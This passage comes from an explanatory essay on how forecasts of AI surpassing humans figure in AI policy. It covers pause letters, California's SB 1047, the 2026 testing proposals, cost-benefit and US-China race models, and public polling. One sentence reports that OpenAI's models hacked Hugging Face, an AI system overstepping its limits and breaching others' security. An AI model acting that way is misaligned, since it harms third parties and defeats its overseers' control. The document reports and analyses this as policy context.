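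If the public lumps all AI warnings together, Musk's missed dates could also make Hubinger less believable, even though Hubinger gave a probability of extinction and not a date for AI to surpass people. Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade leaves a 90% chance that humanity will still be here in 2036. If it is, many people would probably remember the estimate as a false alarm, even though it could have been reasonable.

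## How are these forecasts used in the debate over AI policy?

Forecasts of when AI will surpass humans play a smaller part in policy campaigns than in news coverage. Most of the prominent letters, bills and proposals since 2023 are based on a general claim that powerful AI could be dangerous, so their backers didn't have to agree on when the danger would arise or how likely it was.

| Episode | What its backers wanted | Date or probability used | What followed |
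|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023, pause letter | A six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Neither | No leading company paused |
| May 2023, extinction statement | Global priority for reducing the risk of extinction from AI | Neither | The head of the European Commission quoted it |
| August 2024, Musk's support for California's SB 1047 | Safety testing and liability for the most expensive models | Neither | The governor vetoed the bill |
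| October 2025, superintelligence statement | A ban on superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees | The companies' own goal, "in the coming decade" | No ban |
| July 2026, Hassabis's standards body | Tests of leading models before release | AGI within "a few short years" | Musk endorsed it |
| July 2026, Musk's peer review plan | Tests of each company's models by its rivals | Neither | Musk was still urging it in September |
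| July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier" | Tools that would make a slowdown possible | Neither | Altman said he had raised pacing with the White House |

### From the pause letter to the superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gathered 27,565 signatures within about six weeks for its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signers wanted AI companies to use a six-month pause to write shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. If the companies refused, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and legal liability for harm from AI. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the pause would not have affected most AI research or products already on the market.

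Because the letter gave no date for AGI, people with very different forecasts could sign it. Musk and Marcus both signed, although Marcus thinks AGI is far off.

Musk had other ties to the campaign. Carrier Management (2023) reported that his foundation was the institute's biggest contributor. He also incorporated xAI that month, so a pause by the leading companies would have given his new company time to catch up.

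The nonprofit Center for AI Safety's extinction statement was a single sentence that placed the danger from AI alongside that of pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no policy, which probably made it easier for the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to sign. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it out in her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023.

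By the time of California's SB 1047, Musk had published a date and a probability, but he used neither to support the bill. He wrote on X that backing it was "a tough call" and that he had long favored regulating AI like any other product that might endanger the public. According to Fox Business' *Elon Musk endorses California AI regulation bill*, the bill applied to developers who spend more than $100 million on a model. They would have had to test the model and build in safeguards, and the state could have sued them if it caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. LEAP's smaller AI disaster involves 200 times that much damage, so the bill made sense even to someone who never expected superintelligence.

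Fortune (2024) reported in August that Hinton supported California's SB 1047, while LeCun and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later. He agreed in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that AI was advancing at "an impressive pace". But he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give people "a false sense of security". According to Fortune (2024), Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that the veto left AI companies with no binding restrictions from US policymakers, because Congress was paralyzed on technology.

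The Future of Life Institute also organized the superintelligence statement. Its signers wanted a prohibition on building superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The time frame they mentioned was the companies' stated goal, not a forecast by the signers. Even if the companies were exaggerating, the signers could still object to what the companies were trying to build.

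### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, Hassabis argued that AGI could arrive within "a few short years" and that the United States should therefore lead a body to test the most advanced models before release. Webull's *Elon Musk Just Agreed With Google* compares the proposed body to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. Companies would fund the body and the federal government would oversee it. Reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become binding, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

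Musk endorsed that idea, but he proposed a looser arrangement in his interview with The Economist the same month. Under this plan, which Quiroz-Gutierrez describes in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, the leading companies would hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety. Each would give its rivals a week or two of early access to a new model, and the government would act only if a company ignored a flagged problem. Musk wanted this to begin "immediately" and thought even six months was a long delay. He doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model was safe to release.

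The letter Musk signed in 2023 warned against leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", but under his plan those leaders would make most of them. They know the technology best and would be keen to find a competitor's mistakes. They could also exaggerate a flaw to delay a rival, or review one another leniently because each will soon need the others' approval. When he proposed the plan, xAI didn't belong to the Frontier Model Forum, where six large companies already share information about threats.

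凤凰网's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026) reports that Musk repeated the proposal in September at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles and included leading Chinese companies in it. Including them would be hard to arrange, because the US government barred all foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models in June and would be unlikely to welcome a plan to show the next ones to Chinese competitors before release.

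The summer's other large appeal was "Pacing the Frontier", a late-July letter from AI employees. Its early signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of slowing down, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

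Events seem to have prompted these proposals more than forecasts did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic called for a global pause mechanism in June, when it disclosed that its AI was writing more than 80% of the company's code. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week after OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. Altman said the hack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that it also prompted Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, to call for more regulation.

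### Officials who cite forecasts

Some officials have nevertheless repeated particular forecasts. In a speech on the EU budget in May 2025, von der Leyen said that AI had once seemed likely to approach human reasoning only around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year." The 2050 date was close to those in the expert surveys, while 2026 was earlier than most company leaders' dates for AGI. A group of scientists later asked her to retract the claim, complaining that it relied on statements by the heads of AI companies.

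The same month, US Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read Kokotajlo's scenario, *AI 2027*, and was worried about such things. But he doubted that the United States could pause AI development, because China might continue.

These two cases show that forecasts can affect policy in different ways. Von der Leyen used an early date to argue for spending on technology, though the same date could as easily support a pause. Vance took a frightening scenario seriously and still saw a reason to continue developing AI.

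### The argument for acting early

Many proposals share an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. AI far more capable than today's may arrive soon.
2. It may cause a catastrophe.
3. Governments need years to write rules and put them into effect.
4. They should therefore start now, before anyone can be sure of the date or the danger.

The claim that rules take years to put in place has good support. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, but its powers to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models were due to take effect only in August 2026. If a government had started work on a rule when the pause letter appeared in March 2023, and the work had taken three years, the rule would have been ready in March 2026, a few months before the Hugging Face attack.

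Governments can act much faster when they already have the legal power. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models relied on existing export controls, so it needed no new law. But the order applied to foreigners rather than to any particular danger, and Anthropic had to withdraw both models from everyone for several weeks. A government that waits for an emergency will probably have to use whatever laws already exist.

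The argument only requires that AI *may* arrive soon, so it does not depend on the forecast dates being reliable. Many forecasters have missed or revised their dates, but this unreliability is as much a reason to doubt a late date as an early one.

Uncertainty is a bigger problem for the content of an early rule. The pause letter set its threshold at GPT-4, which many ordinary products have since surpassed. A permanent law with that threshold would now cover a large part of the industry. Newsom made a similar point in his veto message, writing that methods for dealing with catastrophic risk were still changing quickly.

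### Is a three-year rule worth starting?

Suppose a rule takes three years to write, and a government can start at the end of 2026 or wait until the end of 2029. The rule is useful only if it is in force when AI reaches some dangerous threshold.

| Threshold reached | Start at the end of 2026 (ready at the end of 2029) | Start at the end of 2029 (ready at the end of 2032) |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | In time | Too late |
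| 2050 | In time, about 20 years early | In time, about 17 years early |
| Never | Not needed | Not needed |

Waiting does harm only if the threshold falls between the two completion dates. If it comes in 2050 or never, the government loses nothing by waiting and saves companies three years of compliance costs. Whether to start now therefore depends on how likely the threshold is to fall between those dates, and a dispute over whether it will come in 2050 or never has no bearing on the decision.

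Someone who shares Musk's expectations might put the chance of AGI arriving in those three years at 50%. LEAP's median expert gives AGI roughly a 20% chance by 2039, so 3% for the same three years would be reasonable. Suppose that compliance costs $1 billion a year, and that having the rule in force cuts the chance of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people by a tenth of a percentage point. Starting three years early then costs an extra $3 billion. It saves 400,000 lives on average if the chance of AGI is 50%, at $7,500 each, compared with 24,000 lives if the chance is 3%, at $125,000 each.

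American regulators commonly accept costs of around $10 million per life saved, so in this example both figures support starting now, despite the large disagreement about dates.

The assumption about how much the rule reduces the risk matters much more. If the reduction were a hundredth of what the example assumes, the cost per life at a 3% chance would be $12.5 million, and waiting would be slightly better. An error that large is quite possible, given that changing the question's format moved college graduates' estimates of extinction risk by far more. The example also leaves out the cost of any delay to useful technology. At a 3% chance, that cost and the compliance costs together would have to stay below $240 billion for the rule to be better than waiting.

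A government can draft a rule now and bring it into force only when AI passes a specified test. It would then pay for the drafting but avoid years of needless compliance costs. "Pacing the Frontier" is close to this idea, since its signers want the ability to slow down but don't want to do so yet. Someone would still have to choose the test, and forecasters have struggled to agree on what would count as AGI.

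The risk of smaller harms also weakens the case for waiting. LEAP's median expert thinks a smaller AI disaster is more likely than not by 2050, and rules on testing and security could reduce that risk even if AI never surpasses human intelligence.

### Do warnings help large companies write the rules?

Critics suspect that AI companies warn of catastrophe partly to get rules that favor them. An established company can afford lawyers and safety teams that a start-up can't, and a licensing system could keep new competitors out. Company leaders' motives for predicting that AI will soon surpass human intelligence are a related problem, but even sincere predictions could lead to rules that protect their companies.

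The companies' lobbying doesn't fit the simplest version of this suspicion, which is that they want strict regulation. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, who accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists "to do the very opposite". He cited OpenAI's attempts to weaken or defeat bills in Massachusetts and other states that would require outside audits. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards no government yet requires, including a policy for reporting serious incidents. Anthropic had worked to keep the final version of California's SB 1047 from becoming too burdensome.

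This behavior fits the narrower suspicion that companies want rules they can control. Outside audits would give power to someone else, while an industry-funded standards body or review by rivals would leave much of it with the companies. SB 1047 is a poor example of rules that favor large firms, because it exempted developers who spend less than $100 million on a model, and Newsom vetoed it partly because it left out smaller models. The objection therefore justifies looking at who writes and enforces a rule, but it is a weak reason to have no rule.

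Musk has accused his rivals of a different inconsistency. At the All-In Summit, he mocked companies that cite a 10% chance of destroying humanity and then ask investors how many shares they would like. 凤凰网 reported that Anthropic was preparing to raise as much as $100 billion by selling shares. But Musk's company SpaceX had sold shares to the public three months earlier, and he also put the risk at 10% or higher.

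He had also reposted Amodei's call for a slowdown and commented that Amodei was right, then explained that he agreed about the danger but not with the whole plan. At the same summit, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that safety is an engineering problem and that companies should concentrate on building AI safely instead of slowing the industry down.

### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

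American policymakers raise Vance's objection to a pause more often than any other. The objection is serious because the gap between American and Chinese AI is small. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, reached the level of the best American systems in summer 2026. A pause would also have a domestic cost, since about 40% of the value of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios.

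The strength of the objection depends on the proposal. The United States would hardly lose its lead over a week or two of testing, but it might if it stopped for years while China continued. Supporters of a long halt therefore usually want China to take part. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement, led by the two countries, that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research while leaving current applications available. Much of the proposal concerns verification, since neither country trusts the other. Nolan reports that other experts compare such a deal to nuclear arms control.

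Axios describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Whether this is accurate depends on how dangerous the race is. In the invented example below, each side gains 100 if it alone races, 60 if both slow down, 40 if both race and nothing if it alone slows down. The risk of catastrophe is the same whether one side races or both do, and a catastrophe leaves each side with a loss of 200 instead of any gain.

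| What the two sides do | No risk | 10% risk | 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| One races and the other slows (payoff to the racer) | 100 | 70 | 40 |
| Both race | 40 | 16 | −8 |
| One races and the other slows (payoff to the one that slows) | 0 | −20 | −40 |

At a 10% risk of catastrophe, a country that expects its rival to slow down still does better by racing, which yields 70, than by slowing down too, which yields 60. An agreement to slow down would therefore need penalties to hold. At a 20% risk, racing against a rival that has slowed down yields only 40, so each country would rather slow down as long as it knows the other is doing the same, and verification could be enough. The preference switches at a risk of about 13%, which is within Musk's range of 10 to 20%.

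The tipping point depends on the assumed payoffs, so the table isn't enough to choose a policy. But it does explain why people who agree on the facts about China can disagree about whether a deal is possible. Someone who puts the risk at 25%, like the median attendee of the safety summit, may think both governments would want to slow down once they understood the danger, while someone who puts it at 1% would see a strong incentive for each government to cheat.

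### What do people want governments to do?

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed it. Given four options for the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News also found that month that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

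In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults, just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. That is about twice the 30% who supported stopping in Quinnipiac's poll. Nearly three-quarters of Bryson Gillette's respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development.

The question formats help reconcile the two results. Quinnipiac made people choose one option, but Bryson Gillette asked about each approach separately, so the same person could support both a pause and slow development. Some people apparently supported nearly every approach. Among respondents who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, although heavy regulation was the group's most popular approach.

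The survey's sponsor and publisher, the Future of Life Institute, also had a position. It had organized the pause letter, and it released the superintelligence statement a few weeks after the interviews. Before answering, respondents read descriptions of advanced AI that mentioned both benefits and risks. One included a forecast, attributed to many researchers, that AI could go from matching experts to far surpassing them within "months or even weeks". Reading such a text could make people more cautious than they would be in an ordinary conversation.

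The survey sorted people by whether they were "bought in" to developing superhuman AI under current conditions, and 64% were not. That closely matches the statement's demand for public buy-in. This doesn't make the answers false, and Quinnipiac and CBS News, which have no campaign to promote, also found large majorities for caution. But the more demanding the policy, the more the result depends on how the pollster asks, so the 86% support for safety standards is better evidence of what the public wants than the two-thirds support for a pause.

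### Why has wide support moved few votes?

Politicians have little to fear from voters who agree with a policy but care more about something else. Six percent of voters told The Argument that AI was a top issue. If 86% of them want safety standards, they make up about 5% of all voters. Many of them will already be loyal to a party, so a candidate who opposes standards risks losing very few votes.

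Candidates may not give voters a clear choice on AI safety, because hardly any of them campaign against it. In a Quinnipiac poll, 91% of Americans said guardrails for AI were important. Lawmakers disagree about which models to cover, who should test them and what should happen when one fails. Company lobbyists follow those details more closely than most voters do.

Pollsters also ask about downsides only in general terms. Quinnipiac mentioned slower development, which may not seem like much of a loss to the 53% who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. It didn't mention lower share prices or China taking the lead in AI. Support might fall once opponents of a bill raise these two possibilities.

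President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that set up government access to powerful AI models for up to 30 days before release, Fortune (2026) reports. But companies take part voluntarily, and the order rules out any federal requirement to obtain a license or clearance before releasing a model.

### Has a government already restricted a model's release?

In the same survey that covered catastrophic risks, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034, and the median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030. Panelists who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who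 expected a later one argued that such voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology rather than its release.

The survey closed on 10 June 2026. Two days later the US government issued its order against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute decided the order didn't count, because both models had already been released.

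In a closer case within the next two weeks, the White House asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied, and released the model to the public about two weeks later, after government tests.

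Accounts differ on whether OpenAI had a choice. The company described the limits as voluntary. A White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But a source told Tom's Hardware that the US government had warned OpenAI not to release the model without approval. The government had also just forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, so OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as an order.

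The GPT-5.6 case does not count as the event LEAP asked about if the restriction must be binding, but it does if pressure that a company can't safely refuse is enough. The stricter reading is more natural, because some panelists had specifically contrasted voluntary restraint with action by the state. On the looser reading, the event happened about two weeks after the survey closed, and the experts had given it far too low a chance of happening so soon. Their 25% chance by the end of 2028, spread evenly, is about 1% a month.
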